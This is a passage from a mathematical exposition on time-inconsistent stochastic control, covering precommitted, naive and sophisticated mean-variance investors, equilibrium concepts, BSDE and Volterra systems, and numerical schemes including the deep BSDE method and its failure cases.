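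Basak and Chabakauri (2010), in *Dynamic Mean-Variance Asset Allocation*, found the time-consistent portfolio by including this term and working backward. Each self takes the later selves' choices as given and maximizes the expected value of the next self's objective minus 1/(2c) times the variance of the next self's forecast of final wealth. Suppose cash earns nothing and a share has average growth rate μ and volatility σ. In the last short period, of length h, holding an amount π in the share adds μπh to the mean and σ²π²h to the variance, so the best amount is cμ/σ². This amount does not depend on wealth, so the forecast of final wealth moves one for one with wealth in the period before. Each earlier self therefore faces the same calculation and makes the same choice. Basak and Chabakauri also solve the problem for general incomplete markets, where the investor hedges against changes in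 the market.

The precommitted investor holds

(μ/σ²)(x_0 + c e^{λ²T} − X_t),  with λ = μ/σ,

where x_0 is her initial wealth. Karnam and colleagues give this formula for μ = σ = 1. She has a fixed target and buys more of the share the further she is below it. The naive investor solves the same problem again at every instant with her current wealth in place of x_0, so she holds (μ/σ²)c e^{λ²(T−t)}.

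Take μ = 8 per cent, σ = 20 per cent, T = 10 years, x_0 = 100 and c = 10.

| Investor | Amount in the share | Mean gain | Standard deviation | Value of the gain at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 99 at first, then 2 × (149.5 − wealth) | 39.5 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| Consistent | 20 throughout | 16.0 | 12.6 | 8.0 |
| Naive | Falls steadily from 99 to 20 | 39.5 | 34.3 | −19.3 |

The naive investor has the same mean as the precommitted one and three times the variance. By her initial standard, she would have done better to stay in cash. The precommitted investor does best by that standard, but after five years she may find her plan hard to follow. If her wealth has fallen to 80, the plan requires her to borrow and hold 139 in the share, while a fresh calculation would give 45. If her wealth has risen to 130, the plan calls for only 39, while a fresh calculation would still give 45.

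Defining the naive investor takes some care in continuous time, because she drops each plan the moment she adopts it, and a plan followed for a single instant has no effect on her wealth. Chen and Zhou (2022), in *Naïve Markowitz Policies*, let her re-plan at intervals of 2^{−n} and take the limit of her wealth as n grows. Their investor minimizes variance for a given target growth of her current wealth. They prove that the policy she actually follows is inefficient, meaning that from every date and level of wealth another policy has the same mean and a lower variance. She always puts a larger fraction of her wealth into shares than two kinds of consistent planner from earlier work.

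### Which agent is rational?

Karnam and colleagues argue that the precommitted plan is often the right answer, because it solves the problem the agent originally set. The consistent plan usually has a different value at the start, so it solves a different problem. In some applications, the decision maker is also bound to the original plan. For example, a principal who has signed a contract with an agent cannot rewrite it whenever her preferences change.

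It is hard to say why the first self should decide. In the task example, precommitment forces the agent at date 1 to do something worth −2 to her then. If the problem had begun one date earlier, a still earlier self would have had the right to bind both. Strotz compared the situation to a family of brothers in which the oldest divides the income of an estate each year and then dies, leaving the decision to the next. He thought that deciding whose wishes should count was the familiar problem of comparing one person's welfare with another's, and that it might have no answer.

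Strotz nevertheless suggested letting people bind themselves to a division of resources between future dates, as long as the commitment started a couple of years later. A person in 1955 is probably as good a judge as anyone of how to divide resources between 1960 and 1970, because both dates are far away. Strotz worried about commitments that bring immediate pleasure but harm the more distant future, such as selling oneself into bondage.

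Under consistent planning, no self has special authority and the agent carries out the plan, but the results can be poor. In an example adapted from Karnam and colleagues, a smoker at every date gives smoking a weight that falls linearly over time, from 1 now to 0 in a year and −1 in two years. With three years left, her best plan is to smoke for one year and then quit, which is worth 0.5. But each self prefers to smoke now and cannot influence what later selves do, so even the sophisticated smoker never quits. That outcome is worth −1.5 at the start, while never smoking would be worth 0. Every self with more than two years left would be better off if no self smoked from then on, but those with less than two years left would be worse off.

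In *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?*, Zhang (2023) constructs a case in which every self before the final date would be better off under another plan. The agent chooses a number α_t between −1 and 1 at each date up to T = 1, and at date t her cost is

∫_t^T p_s α_s Y_s ds,  with Y_s = ∫_s^T α_r dr,

where p alternates between 1 and 6 on intervals that become shorter and shorter towards T. The only consistent plan is α = 0 throughout, which costs 0. If later selves choose 0, a self who deviates for a short time while p is constant pays p/2 times the square of her total deviation, so no self wants to deviate. But if all selves choose 1 while p is 1 and −1 while p is 6, the cost is negative at every date before T, and −1/32 at the start.

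Zhang argues that choosing the consistent plan here would be unwise. Two prisoners who cannot trust each other may have to accept a bad equilibrium, but a person has no reason to treat her own future selves as opponents. The counterargument is that the better plan requires her to trust those future selves, and that trust is in doubt. While p is 1, which is three quarters of the time, the current self could lower her own cost by choosing −1 instead of 1. So the disagreement is about whether a person can keep an intention that she would now like to abandon. The better plan is available to her only if she can, and that ability is a form of commitment.

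Naive behaviour can fail in the same way. In Zhang's example, an agent always wants to do nothing now and more at later dates. Her ideal action at any date is twice the time until then. She therefore never acts, and at date t her total shortfall is (T − t)². Doing T − t at each date t would reduce the shortfall by a sixth at every date. Chen and Zhou nevertheless decline to rank the three kinds of agent, because there is no common criterion for comparing them.

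### Changing the objective so that the plan survives

Karnam and colleagues propose letting the objective itself change over time. The agent keeps her original objective at date 0, and the later objectives are chosen so that the original plan remains optimal. For the mean–variance investor, it is enough to change her risk tolerance. At date t it must be

c_t = e^{−λ²(T−t)} (x_0 + c e^{λ²T} − X_t),

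where X_t is her wealth under the original plan. In the numerical example, c_t after five years is 31 if her wealth has fallen to 80 and 8.8 if it has risen to 130, compared with 10 at the start. An investor whose tolerance for risk really triples after such a loss would have no reason to abandon the plan.

This formula uses the optimal plan to construct the preferences that justify it, and the same construction works for any problem that has an optimal plan. Karnam and colleagues therefore look for a function Φ(t, y) that can be found without knowing the plan. It must equal the original objective φ at date 0, and Bellman's principle must hold when Φ(t, ·) is used to evaluate the vector of BSDE values at each date t. Their definition does not require an optimal plan to exist. They prove that such a function exists when nothing is random, and also when φ is linear and the generator is linear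 in Y and Z. Existence is an open question for nonlinear problems with randomness.

For the smoker, one choice of Φ gives smoking at date t the weight 1 − t from whatever date she judges it, instead of 1 minus the distance to t. The weight now depends only on the calendar date, which Strotz's theorem allows, and she quits after one year as planned. These are her first self's weights, so the new objective removes the conflict by giving every later self the first self's preferences.

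Strotz similarly supposed that people are born with discount weights that fall steeply near the present, and that parents and social pressure teach them to discount at a constant rate. In some people the training changes their tastes, so they no longer feel conflict. Others keep their original tastes and only learn to act consistently, and they still lapse occasionally and welcome a chance to commit themselves. A dynamic utility describes the first group. Whether the mean–variance investor belongs to that group depends on how her attitude to risk actually changes after gains and losses. Zhang likewise leaves the choice between the original and the changing objective to the agent's preferences.

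If only the value of the original plan matters, one can calculate it without choosing any later objectives. Karnam and colleagues start the BSDE system from a trial value y and run it forward, choosing the controls and Z to minimize the expected squared distance from ξ at the final date. This is an ordinary time-consistent control problem. The minimum is zero exactly when some plan attains y or comes arbitrarily close to it, and the original value is the largest φ(y) among such y. For the mean–variance investor, y consists of a mean and a mean square, so the last step is a search over points in a plane.

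## The equations for a sophisticated agent's plan

A sophisticated agent cannot commit her later selves to a plan, so she needs one that none of them will abandon. If she decides once a day, this means that no self gains by changing her own day's action while all later selves keep to the plan. In continuous time every plan passes this test, because an action that lasts for a single instant has no effect. Ivar Ekeland and Ali Lazrak therefore let each self control a short period of length ℓ.

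Let J(t, α) be the value of a plan α as the self at date t judges it. Let α^ℓ be the plan that does something else from t to t + ℓ and then returns to α*. The plan α* is an equilibrium strategy if, for every ε > 0, all sufficiently short deviations satisfy

J(t, α^ℓ) ≤ J(t, α*) + εℓ.

The gain from any deviation tends to zero as its length ℓ does, so the definition uses the gain per unit of time. Someone who could earn 3 more per hour by deviating gains only 0.05 in a minute, but her plan violates the condition for every ε below 3.

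In Ekeland and Lazrak's definition, the threshold for a "sufficiently short" period may depend on the date, the state and the deviation. Hernández and Possamaï require one threshold for all of them, though only along paths that can occur. A period of length s then splits into short ones whose errors add up to at most εs, which goes to zero as ε does. This lets them prove a version of Bellman's principle directly from the definition.

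### Gains that the definition ignores

A plan can meet the condition even if a self would gain by deviating for a time ℓ, provided the gain shrinks faster than ℓ. Suppose a person can walk along a line at a speed of at most 1, and each self's reward is half the squared distance between where she is now and where she will be at T. Never moving is an equilibrium, because a self who walks for a time ℓ gains ½ℓ², which is less than εℓ once ℓ is below 2ε. Yet every self would gain by walking for any length of time, however short. If she walked in one direction throughout, the self at t would get ½(T − t)² instead of 0.

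For this reason Huang and Zhou (2018), in *Strong and Weak Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, call such plans weak equilibria. In a strong equilibrium, any given deviation gains nothing once ℓ is small enough. Their agent controls the rates at which a system jumps between finitely many states. They characterize both kinds of equilibrium, prove that both exist under a compactness condition on the permitted rates, and construct a weak equilibrium from which one self would prefer to deviate. They also show that equilibria of discrete-time models converge to weak equilibria as the time step shrinks, but the limit need not be strong.

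In their survey *Who Are I*, He and Zhou (2021) report three known problems in which no strong equilibrium exists. The mean–variance investor of the previous section shows how this can happen. Her consistent plan is to hold 20 in the share throughout. Suppose the self at time t instead holds 2 × (10 − her gain since t) for a short time ℓ, in years. She starts at 20 as planned, but then holds less after gains and more after losses, which lowers the variance. This raises her objective by about 0.064ℓ², or 0.0004 for a month.

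He and Jiang's regular equilibrium avoids this difficulty by testing a plan only against deviations that start with a different action. The mean–variance plan passes because a self who starts by holding 21 loses 0.002 per unit of time, and this loss is larger than any gain of order ℓ² when ℓ is small.

Wang (2025), in *Closed-loop strong equilibria for time-inconsistent control problems with higher-order moments*, finds that the mean–variance plan is strong when the market's parameters are constant, but a plan that also accounts for skewness and kurtosis need not be. Wang tests plans against spike deviations, which must exclude holdings that react to gains since t, because the mean–variance plan would fail against them. Whether a plan is strong therefore depends on which deviations one allows.

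### One value for each judge

Consider an agent whose time inconsistency comes from discounting. Let f(s, t, x, a) be the reward at date t from action a in state x, as the self at date s judges it, and let g(s, X_T) be the final reward. The state X has volatility 1 and drift b(t, x, a). In the weak formulation, X − X_0 is a Brownian motion W under the reference probability.

For a fixed plan α*, each judging date s again has its own BSDE, now with a term for the drift:

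−dY^s_t = [f(s, t, X_t, α*_t) + b(t, X_t, α*_t) Z^s_t] dt − Z^s_t dW_t,  with Y^s_T = g(s, X_T).

The agent's own value at t is V_t = Y^t_t, the diagonal of this family, where the judging date and the current date coincide. Over a short period h it changes by

V_{t+h} − V_t = (Y^t_{t+h} − Y^t_t) + (Y^{t+h}_{t+h} − Y^t_{t+h}).

The left bracket follows the BSDE of the judge at t. The right bracket is the effect of replacing this judge with the next one, which is approximately hD^t_t, where D^s_t is the derivative of Y^s_t with respect to s. The generator for V is therefore the usual generator minus D^t_t. With exponential discounting at rate δ, D^t_t equals δV_t, so the correction is the ordinary discount term.

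For example, let dX = a dt + dW with X_0 = 0. The agent chooses the effort rate a, which gives her disutility ½a² per year, and receives X_T at T = 3 years. She gives anything u years ahead the weight 1/(1 + u). The self at t gives her current effort full weight and the reward the weight 1/(4 − t), so she chooses a = 1/(4 − t). The self at time 0 would have preferred more effort at all times strictly between 0 and 3.

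| Date | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium effort | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Effort the first self would choose | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

The first self values the equilibrium at 0.216 and her own plan at 0.234. At the start, the ordinary generator aZ − ½a² is 0.031 and the correction D is 0.034. D is positive because a self closer to the reward values the same plan more highly.

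### The system of Hernández and Possamaï

The equilibrium action must be the best one for the self who takes it, so the two kinds of equation have to hold together:

−dV_t = [max over a of {f(t, t, X_t, a) + b(t, X_t, a) Z_t} − D^t_t] dt − Z_t dW_t,  V_T = g(T, X_T),

−dD^s_t = [∂f/∂s(s, t, X_t, α*_t) + b(t, X_t, α*_t) R^s_t] dt − R^s_t dW_t,  D^s_T = ∂g/∂s(s, X_T), for every s.

Here α*_t is the maximizing action and R^s is the sensitivity of D^s to the noise. Z determines the action, the action determines all the D^s, and their diagonal enters the equation for V. The system has one correction equation for every judging date, so it is infinite even when the state is a single number. Hernández and Possamaï let rewards, drift and volatility depend on the whole past of X, which is an advantage over equations for functions of the current state.

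They prove that the system is both necessary and sufficient for an equilibrium. If the data are regular enough, any solution of the system gives an equilibrium, which is all that earlier work on problems of this kind usually proved. Conversely, every equilibrium in their sense gives a solution of the system and maximizes the bracket in the equation for V. The solutions therefore account for every equilibrium, and if the system has exactly one solution, there is exactly one equilibrium.

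The same equations show that a sophisticated agent behaves exactly like a time-consistent agent with running reward f − D^t_t. This is of little use for finding the plan, because D depends on the plan.

The existence and uniqueness theorem covers only the case in which the agent doesn't control the volatility. Its proof uses repeated guessing, as for an ordinary BSDE, and compares all the guesses under a single reference probability. The theorem assumes that the maximized reward and the maximizing action are Lipschitz in Z, and that the data vary smoothly with the judging date. If the agent controls the volatility, V solves a second-order BSDE, which must hold under many probabilities at once, but the corrections D^s come from the equilibrium plan and its own probabilities. Hernández and Possamaï prove necessity and sufficiency in this case too, but not that a solution exists or is unique.

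Portfolio choice falls into this harder case, because the amount invested in shares determines the volatility of wealth. For an investor with power utility and a general discount function, Hernández and Possamaï find an equilibrium by guessing a solution and checking it. The discount function affects only the investor's consumption, not the fraction of wealth she holds in shares. With logarithmic utility, the discount function 1/(1 + u) and ten years left, she consumes at a rate of 40 per cent of her wealth a year.

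### The extended Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations

Tomas Björk, Mariana Khapko and Agatha Murgoci had already written such a system as partial differential equations when everything depends on the current state. Let J(s, t, x) be the value of the equilibrium plan at date t and state x for the judge at s. Then

∂V/∂t + max over a of [f(t, t, x, a) + b ∂V/∂x + ½σ² ∂²V/∂x²] − ∂J/∂s(s, t, x) at s = t  =  0,

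and for each s, J solves the linear equation for a fixed plan. In terms of the BSDEs, V_t = V(t, X_t) and D^s_t = ∂J/∂s(s, t, X_t).

Their framework also allows rewards that depend on the state from which the agent judges, and nonlinear functions of the expected final state. For the mean–variance investor, the additional function is the forecast m(t, x) of final wealth, and the correction is the variance of this forecast over the next instant, divided by 2c. Her equation is

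∂V/∂t + max over π of [μπ ∂V/∂x + ½σ²π² ∂²V/∂x² − σ²π²(∂m/∂x)²/(2c)] = 0.

Wealth moves V and m one for one, so the best amount is cμ/σ², as the previous section found by working backward.

Björk and his colleagues proved that a smooth solution of the equations gives an equilibrium, but they derived the equations only formally. Xue Dong He and Zhaoli Jiang later made the derivation rigorous under strong conditions on the plan. Kristoffer Lindensjö proved that an equilibrium must solve the equations if its value functions are smooth, but value functions are often not smooth even in ordinary control problems.

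One way around the need for smoothness appears in *Equilibrium under Time-Inconsistency* (2026). The agent first receives an additional reward for randomizing her actions, measured by their entropy. This modified problem has a smooth solution. As the additional reward shrinks to zero, the solutions converge to a "strong solution" of the original equations, one whose derivatives need not exist at every point, and this is enough to give an equilibrium. (A strong solution of the equations is unrelated to a strong equilibrium.)

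### A target that moves with the state

When the agent's preferences depend on the current state instead of the current date, the reference point changes randomly. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo treat this case with a value J(t, x, y) for each state x and fixed reference point y. The agent's value is V(t, x) = J(t, x, x). Itô's formula then gives a correction with three terms: the drift of the state times ∂J/∂y, σ² times ∂²J/∂x∂y, and ½σ² times ∂²J/∂y². Because these terms involve derivatives of J in y, Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo add BSDEs for the first and second derivatives at every reference point.

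The choice of action also changes. A higher state raises V partly by moving the reference point, but the current self keeps her own reference point fixed while she acts. She therefore chooses her action using the sensitivity ∂V/∂x − ∂J/∂y, which equals ∂J/∂x at y = x.

Their example is a government that manages a debt ratio X. It follows

dX = (0.5X + α) dt + 0.5 dW,  with X_0 = 1 and T = 1,

where α is the fiscal adjustment. A government that finds the debt at x wants to minimize the expected value of ∫½α² dt + (Γ/2)(X_T − x)², with Γ = 5. It wants to bring the debt back to the level it inherited, but every later government takes the level it inherits as its own target.

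Trying J = A(t)x² + C(t)xy + (Γ/2)y² + H(t) gives the policy α = −K(t)X with K = 2A + C, and the Riccati system

A′ = −A + 2AK − ½K²,  C′ = −½C + CK,  H′ = −¼A,

with A(T) = Γ/2, C(T) = −Γ and H(T) = 0. At the start K is 0.54, so the adjustment roughly cancels the growth of the debt. It stays above 0.5 for the first half of the period and then falls to zero, since a government about to leave office has no time to miss its target. Raising the debt by 0.01 at the start raises the cost by 0.0054 with the target fixed, but by only 0.0023 if the target moves too.

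The naive government solves the ordinary problem with today's debt as a permanent target. Its K is 0.56 at the start but only 0.43 halfway through, because it counts on later governments to bring debt back to the same target. Solving the equations for all the policies gives these results.

| Policy | Average final debt | Standard deviation | Expected cost at time 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 1.07 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
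| Sophisticated | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Naive | 1.11 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| No adjustment | 1.65 | 0.66 | 2.13 |

Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo report that the sophisticated policy costs less than the naive one at time 0 for every positive Γ, and that the gap grows with Γ. With Γ = 1 the costs are 0.263 and 0.270, and with Γ = 5 they are 0.835 and 0.879. The sophisticated policy achieves only a small part of the cost reduction that commitment would bring. The sophisticated government gets the average debt right, but after a random rise in the debt its successors accept the new level, while the precommitted policy reverses most of the rise.

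This policy is an equilibrium, but it may not be the only one. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo prove uniqueness only for Lipschitz systems, and the generator here is quadratic. They leave open an extension that would cover this case.

The policy also depends on what the later selves hold fixed. In a closed-loop equilibrium, as here, they follow a fixed rule, so a deviation that changes the debt also changes their adjustments. In an open-loop equilibrium they keep their adjustments fixed even if the debt changes, which would make K about 0.53 at the start instead of 0.54. He and Zhou warn that the two equilibria can differ widely in other problems, although they lead to the same path when the problem is time-consistent.

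### Recursive objectives and Volterra equations

With recursive utility, satisfaction depends on future satisfaction, and an agent whose judgement changes has two candidates for it: the satisfaction that she would assign to the future by her present standards, or the satisfaction that her later selves will actually have. A BSDE for each judging date uses present standards throughout. A backward stochastic Volterra integral equation (BSVIE) uses the later selves' own values. Zhao and Hu (2026), in *Optimal control problems of Stochastic Volterra integral equations under Volatility Ambiguity*, recall the general form, which Jiongmin Yong introduced for control problems with memory:

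Y(t) = ψ(t) + ∫_t^T g(t, s, Y(s), Z(t, s), Z(s, t)) ds − ∫_t^T Z(t, s) dW_s.

The final payment ψ(t) and the generator g may depend on the date t at which the agent evaluates the plan. Y(s) under the integral is the value of the self at s. If ψ and g did not depend on t, and g did not contain Z(s, t), this would be an ordinary BSDE.

Suppose someone will receive one unit in ten years. She gives a payment u years away the weight 1/(1 + u), and she enjoys anticipation at a rate of 0.1 times her future satisfaction. If she measures that satisfaction by today's standards, her value today is e/11, or about 0.25. If she uses the satisfaction her later selves will feel, it is 0.58, because they will be closer to the payment and value it more.

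BSVIEs have no flow property, because solving back to time s gives the values of later selves but not the data that earlier selves use to judge the plan. Yong, Qingmeng Wei and Zhiyong Yu therefore divide the horizon into short periods, give one self full control of each, and define the equilibrium as the limit as the periods shrink. They too prove well-posedness only when the agent does not control the volatility. Hanxiao Wang and Yong later used a BSVIE as the objective and argued that it suits recursive utility with general discounting better than a BSDE.

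Hernández and Possamaï find the limit definition hard to work with and object that it requires equilibria to be continuous in time. The two approaches are still connected, because the diagonal correction D^t_t in their system solves a BSVIE.

### Contracts with an inconsistent agent

Volterra equations also appear when a principal hires such an agent. Suppose the agent from the effort example is paid only at T = 3. To make her push at rate 1 throughout, the principal must promise 4 euros for each unit of output produced at the start, falling to 1 euro at the end, because the earliest self gives the payment only a quarter of its weight. The principal must track a value for every judging date, so the state of the principal's problem is a function of that date. Possamaï and Talbi treat this function as a point in an infinite-dimensional space, where the flow property holds again. If the data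 vary smoothly with the judging date, Possamaï and Talbi characterize the principal's value as the unique viscosity solution of an equation on that space. They apply this result to a contract with a sophisticated agent. Approximating the function by finitely many numbers gives an ordinary control problem.

### Too many equilibria, or none

A sophisticated agent's problem can have several equilibria, so finding one may not determine what the agent will do. Hernández and Possamaï cite Nicolas Vieille and Jörgen Weibull's finding that problems with an infinite horizon and non-exponential discounting typically have several equilibria with different payoffs. They also cite an example based on mean–variance investment in which the extended Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations do not single out one equilibrium.

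Suppose a smoker decides each day whether to smoke, and there is no last day. Each day's self gains 1 from smoking and loses 0.1 for each day she will smoke in the next thirty. If her plan is always to smoke, every self gets −2 and would get −3 by abstaining for a day. Another plan is to abstain as long as she has never smoked, and to smoke forever after a single lapse. Every self then gets 0 and would get −2 by smoking. Both plans are equilibria, so whether she smokes depends only on what she expects her later selves to do.

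There may also be no equilibrium. Suppose a task costs 3.5 on the day she does it and brings a benefit of 8 the day after, and she gives half weight to everything after today. Doing the task today is worth 0.5 to her, doing it on any later day is worth 2.25, and never doing it is worth 0. So she waits if she expects to do it later, and does it today if she expects that she otherwise never will. Without a deadline, she would depart from any plan at some date, even if she could choose at random. With a deadline there is an equilibrium, in which she does the task on the last day. For continuous time, Hernández and Possamaï cite an example by Ken Tan, Wei Wei and Xun Yu Zhou of a stopping problem without an equilibrium.

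These cases are consistent with the existence theorems. The uniqueness theorem of Hernández and Possamaï applies to a finite horizon and does not cover choices between stopping and continuing. Many economic models have no final date, and they need a further rule for choosing among equilibria. One rule is to choose the equilibrium that is best for every self, if one exists. The smoker who abstains follows this rule.

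Even a unique equilibrium can be bad, as in Zhang's example from the previous section, where the only equilibrium is to do nothing. The cost at each date depends on the total of the actions still to come, which must be zero at the end because no actions remain. If the total were positive at some date, every self from then on would choose −1, so the total would grow with time and never reach zero. The same argument rules out a negative total. Doing nothing is also a strong equilibrium, so a stricter definition does not exclude it. Zhang suggests that a good plan should be time-consistent and also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other plan is better for some selves and worse for none.

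There is a reply to this within equilibrium theory. Zhang's plans specify an action for each date, whatever happened before. If the agent can also react to her own past conduct, she can follow the better plan and resolve to do nothing from then on if she ever lapses. At every date before the end, the better plan has a negative cost, while a lapse followed by inaction costs at least zero, so no self would lapse. Inaction after a lapse is itself an equilibrium. But every remaining self would then prefer to return to the better plan, so the threat works only if she would stay inactive anyway.

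Foresight can also leave the agent worse off than naivety, as Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed in 1999. Suppose a bottle of wine would give a pleasure of 10 this year, 16 next year, 25 in the third and 40 in the fourth, and the agent gives half weight to all later years. The naive agent plans to wait for the 40, but in the third year she prefers 25 at once to half of 40, so she drinks the wine then. The sophisticated agent foresees this, so in the second year she would compare 16 with half of 25 and drink. She foresees that too, so in the first year she compares 10 with half of 16 and drinks immediately.

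He and Zhou conclude that comparing the kinds of agent is partly about describing how people behave. People do buy commitment devices, and casino gamblers behave much like naive planners. An equilibrium is a prediction of what a sophisticated agent without such a device will do. Its poor results are a reason not to recommend it, but they do not show that the prediction is wrong.

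## How BSDEs are solved numerically

Few BSDEs have an explicit solution. For the rest, a computer repeats the backward calculation from the two-coin-toss example over many short time steps. Suppose the randomness enters through a state X that follows dX = b dt + σ dW, and the terminal condition is g(X_T). The standard scheme has four steps.

1. Divide the time up to T into N steps of length h. Simulate many paths of X forward, and store the noise increments ΔW_n.
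2. On each path, set Y_N = g(X_N).
3. Going back from n = N − 1 to 0, estimate Z_n = E[Y_{n+1} ΔW_n | X_n]/h.
4. With m_n = E[Y_{n+1} | X_n], set Y_n = m_n + f(t_n, X_n, m_n, Z_n)h.

The formula for Z works because Y_{n+1} is approximately Y_n − fh + Z_n ΔW_n. Multiplying by ΔW_n and averaging removes the first two terms and leaves Z_n h.

The controller from the section on control problems wants X to end far from 0 and receives |X_T| at T = 1. Her generator is z²/2 here, because |z| never exceeds 1. With two steps, X moves up or down by √0.5 ≈ 0.707 each time, with equal probability. After a first upward move, X ends at 1.414 or 0, so the mean payoff is 0.707 and Z = ½(1.414 × 0.707)/0.5 = 1. The generator adds the step length times z²/2, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so Y is 0.957. After a first downward move, Z is −1 and Y is again 0.957. Since Y is the same after either move, Z is 0 at the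 start and Y_0 = 0.957. The exact value is 1.020. Four steps give 0.986 and eight give 1.003, so the error roughly halves each time the number of steps doubles.

The general guarantee is weaker because it covers the whole paths of Y and Z. In 2004 Jianfeng Zhang, and independently Bruno Bouchard and Nizar Touzi, proved that the mean squared error is at most a constant times h, so reducing the root-mean-square error tenfold can take a hundred times as many steps. They assumed that the coefficients are Lipschitz in the state, Y and Z and vary regularly in time, and that the payment is a Lipschitz function of X_T. The rate comes from holding Z fixed during each step. For example, if ξ = W_T², then Z = 2W, and its squared change from the start of a step averages 2h over the step. If the payment jumps, as a bet on the sign of W_T does, Z can become very large near T, and convergence is slower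 unless the steps get shorter towards the end.

### Regression and its limits

On a tree, one computes the conditional expectation of Y_{n+1} by averaging over the two branches. Simulated paths almost never pass through the same state twice, so one usually estimates it by regression instead, using least squares to fit a function of X_n, such as a polynomial, to the values of Y_{n+1}. This works because the conditional expectation is the forecast of Y_{n+1} from X_n with the smallest mean squared error.

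Estimating Z is noisier than estimating Y. If Y is about 1 and h = 0.01, Y_{n+1}ΔW_n/h has a standard deviation of about 10, which grows as h shrinks. Subtracting m_n from Y_{n+1} first leaves the mean unchanged and reduces the standard deviation to about 1.4|Z|.

The serious difficulty is high dimension. A grid with ten points for each of 100 state variables would have 10^100 points. A polynomial of degree 2 in 100 variables has 5,151 coefficients, and one of degree 4 has 4.6 million. These must be fitted at every time step, using at least as many paths as there are coefficients. Greater accuracy also requires a higher degree. Han and Long (2018), in *Convergence of the Deep BSDE Method for Coupled FBSDEs*, classify least-squares regression, kernel regression and the Malliavin approach as methods of exponential complexity.

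### Guessing the start and running forward

E, Han and Jentzen (2017), in *Deep learning-based numerical methods for high-dimensional parabolic partial differential equations*, avoided conditional expectations altogether. Their deep BSDE method treats Y_0 as an unknown number y and Z_n as the output of a neural network, a flexible function with many adjustable parameters, applied to X_n. It then runs the equation forward,

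Y_{n+1} = Y_n − f(t_n, X_n, Y_n, Z_n)h + Z_n ΔW_n,

and adjusts y and the networks to reduce the loss E|Y_N − g(X_N)|², the mean squared mismatch at T. The true solution makes this zero in continuous time.

One of their tests was a control problem with 100 state variables, T = 1 and 20 time steps. Its exact value, 4.590, comes from the exponential change of variable and ordinary simulation. The figures are means over five runs.

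| Training steps | Y_0 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 18.4 |
| 500 | 2.28 | 2.18 |
| 1,000 | 3.92 | 0.52 |
| 1,500 | 4.592 | 0.024 |
| 2,000 | 4.598 | 0.023 |

The final relative error was 0.17 per cent, after five and a half minutes on a laptop. For the Allen–Cahn equation, a model of phase separation in physics, the error was 0.30 per cent with 100 variables and T = 0.3. Both figures are errors in Y_0 at a single starting point, and in both tests the solution depends on the 100 variables only through their distance from the origin. Andersson, Andersson and Oosterlee (2025), in *The deep multi-FBSDE method*, doubt that such symmetric problems are representative of other problems of the same dimension.

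The original design, which had about 660,000 parameters in these tests, uses a separate network for each date. *A deep shotgun method for solving high-dimensional parabolic partial differential equations* (2025) points out the drawback that its size grows in proportion to the number of time steps. Other methods keep the backward order but replace the polynomials with networks. *A deep BSDE approach for the simultaneous pricing and delta-gamma hedging* (2025) trains these networks one date at a time, from last to first, to handle options on many assets, where the holder may exercise on several dates.

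### What a small mismatch guarantees

Nobody can observe the error in Y and Z directly, but the mismatch is easy to measure. The a priori estimates connect the two. Suppose for the moment that X does not depend on Y or Z. Any choice of y and adapted Ẑ, run forward in continuous time, gives an exact solution of a BSDE with the right generator f and a slightly wrong terminal condition, Ŷ_T instead of g(X_T). The estimates bound the difference between two solutions by the difference between their terminal conditions, so

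E[sup_t |Y_t − Ŷ_t|²] + E∫_0^T |Z_t − Ẑ_t|² dt ≤ K E|g(X_T) − Ŷ_T|².

When f = 0, the mismatch is (y − Y_0) + ∫(Ẑ − Z)dW, and its mean square is exactly (y − Y_0)² plus the total squared error in Z. Discrete time steps add a term proportional to h to the bound.

The constant K can grow exponentially with the horizon, so over a long horizon a small mismatch may not guarantee a small error. But the actual error can be much smaller than the mismatch. In the control test above, the root-mean-square mismatch was 0.15 and the error in Y_0 was 0.008.

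### When the network also steers the state

In a coupled FBSDE, Y or Z enters the equation for X, so changing the network changes the paths on which the loss is measured. Han and Long proved that the squared errors in X, Y and Z are still at most a constant times the sum of h and the mismatch. Their proof requires a short horizon, coupling that is weak in one direction, or strongly monotone coefficients, and it assumes that Z does not enter the state equation. *Generalized convergence of the deep BSDE method* (2024) extended the analysis towards fully coupled systems.

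Without such conditions, the error can be large even when the mismatch is small. For example, the coupled system from the section on shadow prices has no solution at T = 3π/4. At T = 2.3, just before that, an error of 1 in Y_0 changes the mismatch by only 0.08.

Control problems have a further weakness. In the worked example from the section on shadow prices, the controller starts at X_0 = 2 and pays ½u² per unit of time for the push u and ½X_T² at T = 1. In the coupled equation for the value, u = −Z/σ, so the network for Z also chooses the push. If J(t, x) is the expected cost still to come under that push, the mean squared mismatch is

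(y − J(0, X_0))² + E∫_0^T (Ẑ_t − σ ∂J/∂x)² dt.

The loss is therefore small whenever the cost is predictable, even if it is high. Suppose σ = 0.01 and the network returns 0, so no control is applied. The y that minimizes the loss is then 2.00, with a root-mean-square mismatch of 0.02. The correct value is 1.00, but finding it would lower the loss by only 0.0004.

Andersson and colleagues found failures of this kind. In a control problem with six state variables, the deep BSDE method converged to Y_0 = 28.44 with a good fit to the terminal condition, but the true value is 8.94. Repeated runs gave similar answers, and shorter time steps did not help. When they fixed the initial value y and trained only the networks, the loss was lowest for a y far from the true Y_0, so a better optimiser would not have solved the problem. In another example, where the goal was to drive two components apart,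 the learned control first made them cross, which is suboptimal. They report that the method can also fail on uncoupled equations in two dimensions and seems especially prone to fail when the generator is quadratic.

Their remedy relies on many FBSDEs having the same Y_0. By Itô's formula, subtracting a drift ψ from the state equation and adding ψ·Z to the generator leaves the value function unchanged. They fit one y and one set of networks to two or more such equations at once, then fix y and refit the networks on the original equation. In the six-variable problem, this brought Y_0 close to 8.94, with an error that shrank in proportion to h, and raised the training time from about 400 seconds to at most 700. Their four test problems have at most six variables. They have no theory of why the original method fails or why theirs works, and they choose ψ by hand.

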